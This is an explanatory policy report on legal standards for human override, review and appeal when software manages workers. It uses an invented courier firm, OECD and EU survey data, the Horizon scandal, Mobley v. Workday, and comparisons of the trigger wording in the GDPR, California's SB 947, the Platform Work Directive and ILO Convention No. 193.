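# Minimum legal standards for human override and appeal when software manages workers

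## Algorithmic management and the ways a person can step in

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence, to hire, assign work to, monitor, evaluate and discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of a manager. Lee and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing platforms supervised drivers without a conventional employment relationship (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025, *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*). The practice has since spread to warehouses, banks, hospitals and factories, where the software more often assists managers than replaces them.

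*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines algorithmic management in much the same way and also includes software without AI. A fixed rule that sends a warning after three late deliveries involves no AI, but a courier who gets that warning is no better off than one warned by a machine-learning model. An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about workers or supports a person who makes them, so the term covers both a program that closes accounts and a dashboard that ranks staff for a supervisor.

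Lawmakers in several places have begun to set minimum standards for such systems, requiring that a person be able to override the software, that workers be able to appeal its decisions, or both. How much this protects workers depends on what the person who steps in does, when, and with what authority, none of which is specified by the common phrase "human in the loop".

### A courier's path through the software

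In a hypothetical delivery firm, all 10,000 couriers work through an app. A manager decides beforehand how many couriers the city needs and which documents to accept. When an applicant uploads an identity document and a photograph, software checks the document, compares the two faces and accepts or rejects the application. The manager reviews an application only when the check gives no clear result.

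The new courier then waits for orders. Software chooses who gets each offer and at what price, using location, past speed and the number of orders waiting. Managers set the pay formula and draw the delivery zones, but none of them picks this courier for this order. After each delivery, the software combines the customer's stars, the delivery time and the phone's location record into a rating. A manager, or the vendor that sold the system, chose how much each factor counts. When the rating drops below a threshold, the app sends a warning without anyone at the firm reading it first.

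The next step after the warning is deactivation, which means suspending or closing a platform worker's account and so ending their access to work. Suppose the courier delivers several times to a tower block where the phone loses its signal. The location record shows no arrival and two customers claim refunds, so the software flags the account for fraud under a rule that a manager wrote.

Managers at the invented firm decide a good deal, but in advance and for everybody. The software makes the decisions about each particular courier, at least up to the flag. Riso and colleagues summarise a 2020 typology by Kellogg and colleagues that sorts such software by three functions (direction, evaluation and discipline), and the courier meets all three in a single app.

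Conventional workplaces usually keep more people between the software and the workers. Cheon and Erickson's 2025 ethnography of Amazon warehouses, which Riso and colleagues also review, found that software tracked the workers and supervisors then made their own judgements about attitude, work ethic and odd-looking data. Those judgements significantly changed the outcomes.

Each month the invented firm's software flags 300 accounts for deactivation, which is 3% of the workforce. Thirty of those flags are wrong, meaning the courier did not do what the software flagged. An employee who confirmed every flag without reading it would be right 90% of the time, but the errors come to 360 a year, about one for every 28 couriers. A real firm would not be told how many flags were wrong and would have to find out which ones were.

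### Five arrangements that pass for human control

Human override is the power of a person inside the organisation to change or reject the software's output, before or after it takes effect. Human review is a person's examination of a case in which software played a part, whether or not the worker asked for it. An appeal is a worker's or applicant's request that someone re-examine a decision, which the organisation must answer, correcting any errors. An organisation can have any of these without the others, and the tower-block case shows how much it matters which one it has.

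One way a person can step in is by approving each output. For example, a courier's account might close only after an employee opens the software's flag and presses "confirm" or "reject". This covers every flagged courier, including those who would never complain. But if the employee confirms without examining the case, known as rubber-stamping, no review has taken place. And if the only alternative to "confirm" is a button that asks the courier for more documents, the employee may have no way to override the software.

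A person with the power to override can change the software's decision but has no duty to review it. Suppose a delivery platform's city manager can restore any account at any hour. A courier who is locked out gets the account back only if the manager happens to hear about the case.

Someone who monitors the whole system works with totals. An analyst at the invented firm notices that fraud flags in one district have tripled since the last app update, suspects the location data and switches the rule off there. This can prevent future errors, but it does not reopen accounts that have already been closed. The analyst will also miss an error that affects one courier in an unusual situation, because a single case does not stand out in the totals.

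When review happens at the worker's request, a courier writes to the firm and attaches a photograph of the parcel at the door, and a person there must look at the decision again. The reviewer then has evidence that the software never had. But this kind of review depends on the courier learning of the decision, understanding the reason for it and taking the trouble to write. If only half of the 30 couriers wrongly flagged each month appeal, even a perfect reviewer can correct no more than 15 of the errors.

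An outside tribunal, such as an employment court, can hear both sides and order the firm to reopen a worker's account. Its judges, unlike internal reviewers, are independent of the firm, but a courier without income may not be able to wait for a ruling.

These arrangements can coexist, but a company may not distinguish between them in its publicity. A firm that advertises "human oversight" may employ only the analyst.

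### How common the practice is

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran the widest international comparison, a survey of 6,047 managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the polling company Ipsos interviewed mid-level managers at workplaces of 20 or more people between June and August 2024. Interviewers asked by telephone whether the firm provided software for any of 15 managerial tasks and, if so, whether the manager had personally used it in the past month.

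The table combines figures from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, Stan, and *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD.

| Firm provides software to… | United States | Four European countries (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| do at least one of the 15 tasks | 90% | 79% | 40% |
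| instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% | 8% |
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The United States and Europe look alike in the top row, but the bottom row shows that this similarity means little. A French firm with a rota program and an American firm with automated sanctions both count as adopters. American firms also tend to use more tools. In the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers report ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often provide between three and five.

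Stan argues that so few European firms sanction workers through software because of the law, and the article's headline makes the same claim. The OECD's brief names regulation as one possible reason for the low use of such tools, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and social dialogue (talks between employers and workers' representatives). The survey cannot separate these. Japan is a further reason for caution, since its figure is even lower and the OECD links weak adoption there to a less digitalised business sector. The gap is very large, but it does not prove that override and appeal rights keep the numbers down.

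About 60% of managers told the OECD that the tools improve the quality of their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who use the tools reported at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong. Some 27% could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share said workers' health was inadequately protected. Accountability could also be unclear at the invented firm. When the tower-block courier loses the account, the blame could fall on the manager who wrote the fraud rule, the employee who pressed "confirm" or the vendor that supplied the location software.

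Nearly 90% of managers said their firm has at least one measure to govern the tools, such as guidelines, audits or a complaint channel. The OECD says more research is needed on how well these measures work. Almost two-thirds of firms reported consulting workers, though TUAC objects that the consultations mostly involved managers.

The OECD's adoption rates are higher than those in other surveys. Riso and colleagues compared eight surveys and attributed the difference to larger firms in the OECD sample and to a broad definition, which counts the use of any one of the 15 tools as adoption. In a 2024 survey of more than 41,000 European establishments, which asked about only two kinds of tool, 9% used software to allocate tasks or shifts and 7% used it to monitor performance or behaviour. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) puts the survey's overall figure at 14.5% of firms.

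Surveys of workers give estimates in between, and Riso and colleagues conclude that algorithmic management affects roughly a quarter to a third of European workers. The survey most relevant to override and appeal is a European Commission survey of 70,316 workers, which asked specifically about management by automatic systems "with little or no human input". Of those surveyed, 24% said that such systems allocate their working time or shifts, and 7% said that a poor performance rating could cancel a shift automatically. Algorithmic management is more intensive in platform work. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) reports that three-quarters of respondents in a survey of remote platform workers said their time was constantly tracked.

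The newest figures come from a survey of the EU's small and medium-sized firms and its mid-caps, the next size up. The European Commission published it on 14 October 2026 as a Flash Eurobarometer, one of its regular opinion polls. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of these companies already use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. Because the poll counted the two technologies together, the 42% includes companies that don't use them to manage workers, such as a shop that only has a customer-service chatbot. Customer service was the most common use, at 47%, ahead of monitoring performance and productivity (36%) and logistics, planning and staff scheduling (30%). The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives these as shares of the firms that use the tools. On that reading,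 about 15% of all the companies surveyed monitor performance this way.

In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. 49% of companies said they do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. These figures are all self-reported, and the 90% could include both managers who spend an hour on a case and employees who press "confirm" 300 times a month. Still, the figures show that in Europe the software typically advises a person, so a law that covered only full automation would miss most cases.

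### The main laws

Few of the laws relevant to override and appeal cover all work. Some apply only to platforms, some only to AI and some only to personal data.

- European Union, 2016: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with a rule on decisions that rest solely on automated processing.
- European Union, 2024: the Platform Work Directive, on explanation, human oversight and review for people who work through platforms.
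- European Union, 2024: the AI Act, which classes many AI systems for recruitment and work management as high-risk.
- Seattle, 2023: the App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, in effect since January 2025.
- Australia, 2024: amendments to the Fair Work Act that let platform workers challenge an unfair deactivation.
- United Kingdom, 2025: the Data (Use and Access) Act, which rewrote the British version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.
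- California, 2026: privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology.
- International Labour Organization (ILO), June 2026: Convention No. 193, which Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* describes as the first global labour standard devoted to platform work, and which binds only states that ratify it.

A warehouse worker in the EU whose targets come from a simple rule-based program can fall outside all three European laws. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that the planned EU Quality Jobs Act should close this gap by guaranteeing the same minimum rights across sectors and technologies, including independent human review. As of 30 November 2026, Roxana Mînzatu, the European Commission executive vice-president responsible for the proposal, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December.

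## The harms of centralised control that a standard must prevent

Aloisi and De Stefano want independent human review for workers in every sector. Whether review is the right remedy depends on the harms that occur when software manages people. Many of these harms follow from centralisation, which moves decisions about workers from many local managers to one system, its owner or its vendor. For example, a depot manager who once decided which couriers to warn may now learn of a warning only after the app has sent it.

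### Why decisions move to the centre

Firms used to leave many decisions to local managers because those managers knew things that head office did not. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the same grounds in 1945. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among many people, and much of it is hard to put into words. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains that Hayek's planner also has trouble reacting in time, because conditions change while the information travels.

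*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this case for local decisions. Software can now digitise records, learn experienced workers' habits from transcripts and sensor data, and find patterns that no person could see. Once software has recorded what a local manager knows, head office can use that knowledge to make the decision itself.

Their model has a headquarters and two café managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, which no contract can fully specify. Managers who own their cafés would still profit from that effort if talks with headquarters broke down, so they try harder. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés only if it controls both. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write λ for the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α for the share of the uncoordinated value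 that the manager could realise alone. Central ownership is sure to produce more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could realise a fifth of the value on their own (α = 0.2), coordination would have to raise the value of their effort by more than 60%.

All this assumes that the knowledge can travel. If it stays in the managers' heads, headquarters cannot make use of a café without its manager, and the model favours local ownership. By recording the knowledge, AI brings the condition above into force. It also lets headquarters handle more sites. With N similar managers and the capacity to follow K of them, the condition becomes

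λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

With 50 cafés and the same α, a headquarters that can follow only ten of them needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about six, while one that can follow all 50 needs coordination to raise it by only about 21%.

The clearest evidence predates modern AI and comes from Walmart, which began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 a central system was generating each store's restocking orders, and central managers, rather than store managers, chose what each shop sold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That figure is weaker evidence because it measures market concentration, not who makes decisions within firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to determine whether adopting AI shifts authority within a firm.

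In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also flow outward from the centre. A café chain's headquarters has its own hard-to-describe skills in marketing and supply, and AI could give these to a franchisee, who might then manage without the chain. If AI spreads as widely as the personal computer did, individuals could do work that once took whole departments. This is a serious objection to any forecast that economic power will concentrate. It is less reassuring for a courier, who may have an excellent AI model on their phone but still has no authority to reopen a closed account.

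Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge another limit, the "long tail" of rare situations on which a system has little or no data. The courier's phone losing its signal in the tower block is one example. A dispatcher who knew the district would have discounted the missing location record. Head office took over the decision without that knowledge, and nothing in the model guarantees that firms will wait until they have such knowledge before centralising decisions. The harms below therefore do not depend on whether the long-run forecast is correct.

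### One error across a whole workforce

A local manager's mistakes affect only that manager's team. If 100 managers at the invented firm each supervised 100 couriers, one who misread location records could wrongly warn 100 people at most. The firm's software applies the same misreading to all 10,000. The error is also harder to notice, because no neighbouring depot treats the same case differently. Restoring the tower-block courier's account does not fix the rule, which will flag the next courier who delivers there.

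Britain's worst example is Horizon, an accounting program with no AI that the Post Office introduced from 1999 for the sub-postmasters who ran its local branches. Bugs in the program produced false cash shortfalls, which the Post Office treated as debts. Thousands of sub-postmasters paid money they did not owe, and prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, took more than 900 to court between 1999 and 2015. They treated each shortfall as one person's dishonesty, and someone who examined a single branch's accounts had little chance of seeing the pattern. The High Court did not find that the software could have caused the shortfalls until 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters had sued together.

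Central software is easier to correct than 100 managers, because one change to a rule protects everybody, whereas each manager would have to learn separately. But somebody has to look for the fault, and then for the people it has already harmed.

### One vendor's score at many employers

An error can also spread between firms. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when one algorithm makes every decision of a certain type, by analogy with farmers all planting one crop. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and every good applicant applies to all ten. If the employers share one model that gives each applicant the same answer everywhere, all ten reject the same 10% of good applicants, whereas almost no good applicant would be rejected everywhere if the employers made their errors independently.

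| Share of good applicants wrongly rejected by… | Ten independent screens | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| no employer | 34.9% | 90% |
| some employers but not all | 65.1% | 0% |
| all ten employers | 0.00000001% | 10% |

The average applicant is wrongly rejected once in both columns. But among 10,000 good applicants, the shared model leaves 1,000 rejected by every employer, while with independent errors the chance that even one of them is rejected by every employer is about one in a million. Real job markets fall between these two cases, because human recruiters share prejudices and employers can adjust the software they buy.

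*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examines this pattern, which it calls outcome homogenisation. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant, seems to have experienced it. Firm after firm rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, retell Behm's story but doubt the general argument. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out either way. The table above counts people who pass a screen, not people who are hired.

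They are right about the totals, but a shared model changes the position of the person it misjudges. Someone unfairly turned down by one employer would normally apply elsewhere, but that did not work for Behm. A right to appeal protects individuals, so it has a purpose even if monoculture leaves the unemployment rate unchanged.

Employers may also lose when they share a hiring algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms and found that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of hiring decisions even when it is more accurate case by case. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, neither firm makes an independent assessment. Later work is more reassuring. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically if firms choose strategically instead of all interviewing the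 same top scorers, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its own model of hiring. The case for a legal standard is therefore stronger when based on harm to excluded applicants than on market efficiency.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are now considering who is responsible for a widely used screening tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He sued Workday in February 2023. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the case go ahead on "disparate impact", the theory that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Workday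 denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications.

In July 2024 the court held that Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acts as an agent of the employers it serves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024). If Workday is such an agent, American discrimination law treats it as an employer. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action.

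A further order in June 2026 allowed claims under Californian law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday can be directly liable for its part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable. In July, the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims.

The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September 2026 to certify the lawsuit as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

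In its filings, Workday also disputes that there is a monoculture. The company says two firms built the three contested features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to enable and how to configure them. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a contested feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

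The second argument is weaker than it seems, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications through Workday's system in 2024 and 27 million job offers, or about 13 applications for every offer. The same ratio weakens the most striking figure on the other side. Labor and Employment Law Insights notes that Workday put the number of applications rejected through its system at about 1.1 billion, but a flawless screen would also have rejected most of them.

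### Nobody with the authority to put it right

Centralisation can leave workers unable to reach anyone with the power to change a decision. When a local manager made the decision, the worker knew whom to ask. At the invented firm, a depot supervisor may know the tower-block courier well and believe the explanation, but have no access to the account. The analyst who can switch off the fraud rule has never heard of the courier, and the vendor that supplied the location software deals only with the firm.

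Job applicants face the same problem across employers. Some of the plaintiffs say their rejections arrived within hours, which made them doubt that a person had read the application. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. If both accounts are accurate, an applicant with a wrong score would have to persuade the employers one at a time, without knowing which of them had switched the feature on, and none of them built the software that produced the score.

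A lawsuit does not solve this quickly. More than four years will have passed between Mobley's complaint and the hearing on whether the applicants may sue as a group.

### Pace, pay and discipline out of workers' reach

Workers can also lose when the software works as its owner intended. Brynjolfsson's essay *The Turing Trap* (2022) explains why. A worker with knowledge the firm cannot do without can command higher pay and a voice in decisions. If the firm can transfer that knowledge to a system it owns, the worker loses that voice and power becomes more concentrated.

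Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, centralised much of its shop management in the 1980s. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount, each shop received instructions from a system at headquarters on when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." An employee who found the pace too fast could still complain to the manager, but the manager no longer decided how many people worked the shift.

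The cookie chain's system controlled pace and staffing. A platform can also control pay and discipline, because the same software contains the pay formula for each order and the threshold for each warning. Reviewing individual decisions does little to limit this control. If the invented firm cut the time allowed per delivery by a fifth and a courier appealed against a lateness warning, the reviewer would confirm that the delivery time was recorded correctly. To change the allowance itself, workers need influence over the rule, for instance through collective bargaining.

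### What central systems do better

Local control is not inherently fair, since a depot manager can save the best shifts for friends, or forgive one courier and dismiss another for the same lapse. Hedden and Raghavan say algorithms can certainly make decisions more consistent, though they note that many people doubt algorithms will reduce bias. They also argue that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect and remove, since hiring outcomes follow directly from one ranking. An auditor at the invented firm can run the fraud rule on every courier's record in an afternoon, but cannot test the private judgement of 100 managers this way.

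For this reason a standard should not hand every decision back to the nearest manager. That would bring back managers' favouritism along with their local knowledge, and managers who override hiring scores do not always choose better than the software. A standard can instead keep a consistent rule and require ways to correct it.

### Four tests for a standard

A law on override and appeal can be judged by four questions, one for each harm.

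1. When one case exposes a fault in the software, must the employer find the other people it affected and correct their cases too? Restoring only the tower-block courier's account would fail this test.
2. Can applicants find out that a vendor's score counted against them, and does a correction reach every employer that relies on that score? Winning over one employer out of ten would not be enough.
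3. Can a worker reach a person with the power to reverse the decision before the loss of income does serious damage? A helpline that can only pass on messages does not count.
4. Can workers influence the targets, pay formulas and penalties themselves, even when the software applies them correctly? A right to contest individual decisions does not give them this.

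## Choosing which decisions and systems are covered

A law could pass all four tests and still not help the tower-block courier if it did not cover the decision to close the account. Its drafters have to decide how large a part software must have played in a decision, how seriously the decision must affect the worker, and whether the law covers any software or only AI.

A law's trigger is the degree of software involvement that brings a decision under that law. Existing laws word the trigger in at least four ways, and the differences matter most when software recommends a decision and a person approves it.

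### "Based solely": the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that the article is a ban in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

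The ban has three exceptions. A firm may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU expects a national law that authorises automated decisions to guarantee the same three rights.

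The GDPR's right to human intervention therefore applies only when software makes the decision alone. If the invented firm's software closes the tower-block courier's account with nobody involved, the courier can demand that a person review the case. But if an employee had first pressed "confirm", even carelessly, and a court accepted that as a human decision, Article 22 would give the courier no such right.

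Read literally, "solely" also covers very little, since software in European firms typically advises a person instead of deciding alone.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The CJEU has read "solely" more broadly than the word suggests. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions, much as Workday does in the Mobley case.

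Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint. OQ took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself count as an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays "a determining role" in what another firm decides. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that software had calculated it. The effect on OQ was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

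The court mainly worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how the agency arrives at a score. A European job applicant whom ten employers reject on one vendor's score is in nearly the same position, and the judgment gives that applicant a good argument for seeking an explanation directly from the vendor.

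It is less clear how far the judgment reaches. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. A worker would have to prove that managers use scores in the same way, and the employer holds the evidence. The case also involved three parties, whereas a firm that ranks its own couriers and has its own manager approve the list knows both the method and the outcome, so the gap in legal protection is smaller. The court's reasoning about scores that play a determining role seems to apply to such a firm, but the court did not have to decide that.

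It also did not say how often the person must follow the score. An approval rate alone would be a poor measure of whether someone is really reviewing the flags. At the invented firm, a perfect reviewer would confirm 270 of the 300 flags, or 90%. If the software were right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would confirm 297, and the approval rate would be hard to tell from that of someone who approved every flag without opening a file.

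### Has the EU changed Article 22?

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The changes had not become law as of early December 2026. The Commission's version would make clear that a firm can use an automated decision where Article 22's conditions are met, even if a person could have made the decision. That would make the contract exception easier to use, since a firm would no longer have to explain why it did not ask a manager to decide.

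The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, seemed unconvinced. An early Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. On 21 October the Council agreed its negotiating position on the package, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

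In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR amendments as planned. It also reported on a European Trade Union Institute study, according to which the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data rights. The existing wording applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a new one, and the final text could differ from either side's draft.

### "Primarily": California's SB 947

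Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the software's output must have a person corroborate the decision and must tell the employee what part the software played. Neither duty applies if the employer relies on the software less than that.

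"Primarily" is a better standard than "solely" because a manager's approval no longer exempts a decision from the law. But SB 947 does not define "primarily", and the obvious way to measure it is flawed.

Suppose the invented firm gives each courier a final score, made up of 40% software rating and 60% manager's mark, and dismisses anyone below 50. The manager has no time to assess people and gives everybody a mark of 50. A courier whom the software rates at 80 ends up with

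0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62

and one whom it rates at 30 ends up with

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42

The firm can truthfully say that the software counts for less than half. But the software alone determined who lost their job, because the manager gave both workers the same mark. A better measure would be how many outcomes would have been different without the software's output.

SB 947 partly makes up for the vague word by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. Once an employee shows that the employer used software in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. In this example, the firm would have to defend its 60%, which would be difficult because the marks in the column are identical.

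### "Taken or supported": the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) covers systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people who work through platforms. Its examples include decisions about recruitment, access to assignments, earnings, working time, and the suspension or closing of an account. Software that helps a manager decide is covered even if the manager approves the final decision. The rules also protect couriers who have no employment contract.

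The directive can apply this broadly because it attaches heavier duties to more serious decisions. Its limits on the use of personal data, such as the ban on processing private conversations, extend to automated systems that affect workers "in any manner". A worker can obtain an explanation of any decision that a covered system took or supported. If the platform closes an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons without waiting for a request. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account.

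The ILO's Convention No. 193 refers to decisions generated by an automated system. That plainly includes a decision by software alone to close an account. It is arguable whether the system also "generated" a decision that a manager made on its recommendation, and states that ratify the convention will need to settle this in their own laws.

### Three hundred couriers in ten minutes

Suppose the invented firm's software ranks 300 couriers for deactivation and a manager approves the whole list in ten minutes. The manager spends an average of two seconds on each courier, which is about enough time to read a name.

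| Law | Trigger | Does it cover the 300 deactivations? | Easiest way for the firm to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely" on automated processing | Arguably, if the approval was an empty formality | Have an employee confirm each case |
| California SB 947 | employer "primarily relies" on the output | Yes for employees, no for independent contractors | Add a second ingredient, such as a manager's mark |
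| Platform Work Directive | "taken or supported" by the system | Yes | Deny that the manager used the software's output |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | generated by an automated system | Depends on how a state reads "generated" | Call the output a recommendation |

Under the GDPR, the couriers would argue that the ranking was the real decision because the manager added nothing to it, and they could cite the SCHUFA ruling. They would have a strong case on these facts. But they would first have to learn that the manager made all 300 clicks in ten minutes, and a firm that expected a challenge could spread those clicks over a working day.

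In California, the couriers are covered only if they are employees rather than independent contractors, regardless of how the manager made the decision. If they are employees, the decision easily meets the "primarily" requirement, because the manager looked only at the ranking.

The directive covers the case most clearly. It would apply even if the manager had spent half an hour on each courier, because the software chose which 300 of the 10,000 to look at. This is sensible because a wrong location record can mislead even a diligent manager, and the courier needs the explanation just as much.

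### How a nominal human defeats a trigger

The easiest way for a firm to avoid a narrow trigger is to add a person who approves everything. Reviewing 300 cases properly, at half an hour each, would take the hypothetical firm 150 hours a month. The manager's approval took ten minutes. If the law counts both as human decisions, the firm has a reason to choose the ten-minute approval, and it also benefits because the couriers lose their right to contest the outcome.

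"Generated by" has the same weakness if a state reads it narrowly, because the firm only needs to call the software's decision a recommendation and have someone accept it. "Primarily" would still cover a decision that a manager approves with just a click, but the firm could avoid it by adding a step that looks like judgement. For example, the manager might read a one-line summary of each courier's record before approving. If the same software wrote the summary, the manager would still have no other source of information.

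If the law covers decisions "taken or supported" by software, a firm cannot avoid it by adding a person. It would have to deny that the software played any part, which is harder to sustain when the app's records show a flag at 9.02 and a deactivation at 9.04. But the firm can still use a nominal human at a later stage. The directive requires a human being to take the decision to close an account, and a manager who spends two seconds on it has literally taken it. The "taken or supported" wording only determines which decisions the law covers, so whether the manager reviews anything depends on the duties the law then imposes.

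Firms can also avoid a law by changing the type of decision rather than who or what makes it. Instead of deactivating a courier, the hypothetical firm could leave the account open and have the software offer the courier almost no orders. SB 947 covers discipline and termination, and the firm would argue that this was neither. The directive explicitly covers decisions about access to work assignments, so the tactic would achieve little under it.

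### AI only, or any software

Article 22 of the GDPR refers to automated processing of personal data, and the directive refers to systems that work "by electronic means". Neither requires the system to use AI, so software that applies a simple fixed rule can fall under both. The EU AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI.

California's SB 947 lies in between. It covers computational processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produce a score, classification or recommendation. The law firm CDF Labor Law notes in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that the law is not limited to tools marketed as AI and applies to employers of any size. But a firm whose software warns anyone with three late deliveries could argue that the software only counts deliveries and so falls outside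 the law.

The definition also excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators, databases, and identity and access management tools. Most of these exclusions are harmless, but the one for identity and access management tools might not be. It could exempt an app that locks a worker out when a selfie doesn't match the stored photograph.

Lawmakers have good reason to cover any software. A law confined to AI would miss both the Post Office's Horizon program and the rule that flagged the tower-block courier. It would also encourage firms to replace trained models with cruder rules that may well make more mistakes.

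Such a law would regulate a spreadsheet only when someone used it to help decide something serious, such as which ten couriers to dismiss for lateness. The usual objection is that the law would reach ordinary office tools, but how much it burdens them depends mainly on which decisions it lists.

### The opposite risk: covering everything

Suppose each of the invented firm's couriers makes 20 deliveries a day. The software then allocates 200,000 orders a day, or about six million in a 30-day month, and raises 300 deactivation flags in the same month. A law that required written reasons for every decision that software supported would produce 20,000 letters about orders for each letter about a deactivation. The directive avoids this by requiring most explanations only when a worker asks for them.

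California's first attempt, the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), would have made employers notify workers at least 30 days before introducing an automated decision system for employment-related decisions. The bill defined those decisions very broadly, to include schedules, job tasks, skill requirements and access to training as well as pay and dismissal. Employers would also have had to keep an updated list of all such systems, tell job applicants if they used one in hiring, and stop using customer ratings as a system's only or main input.

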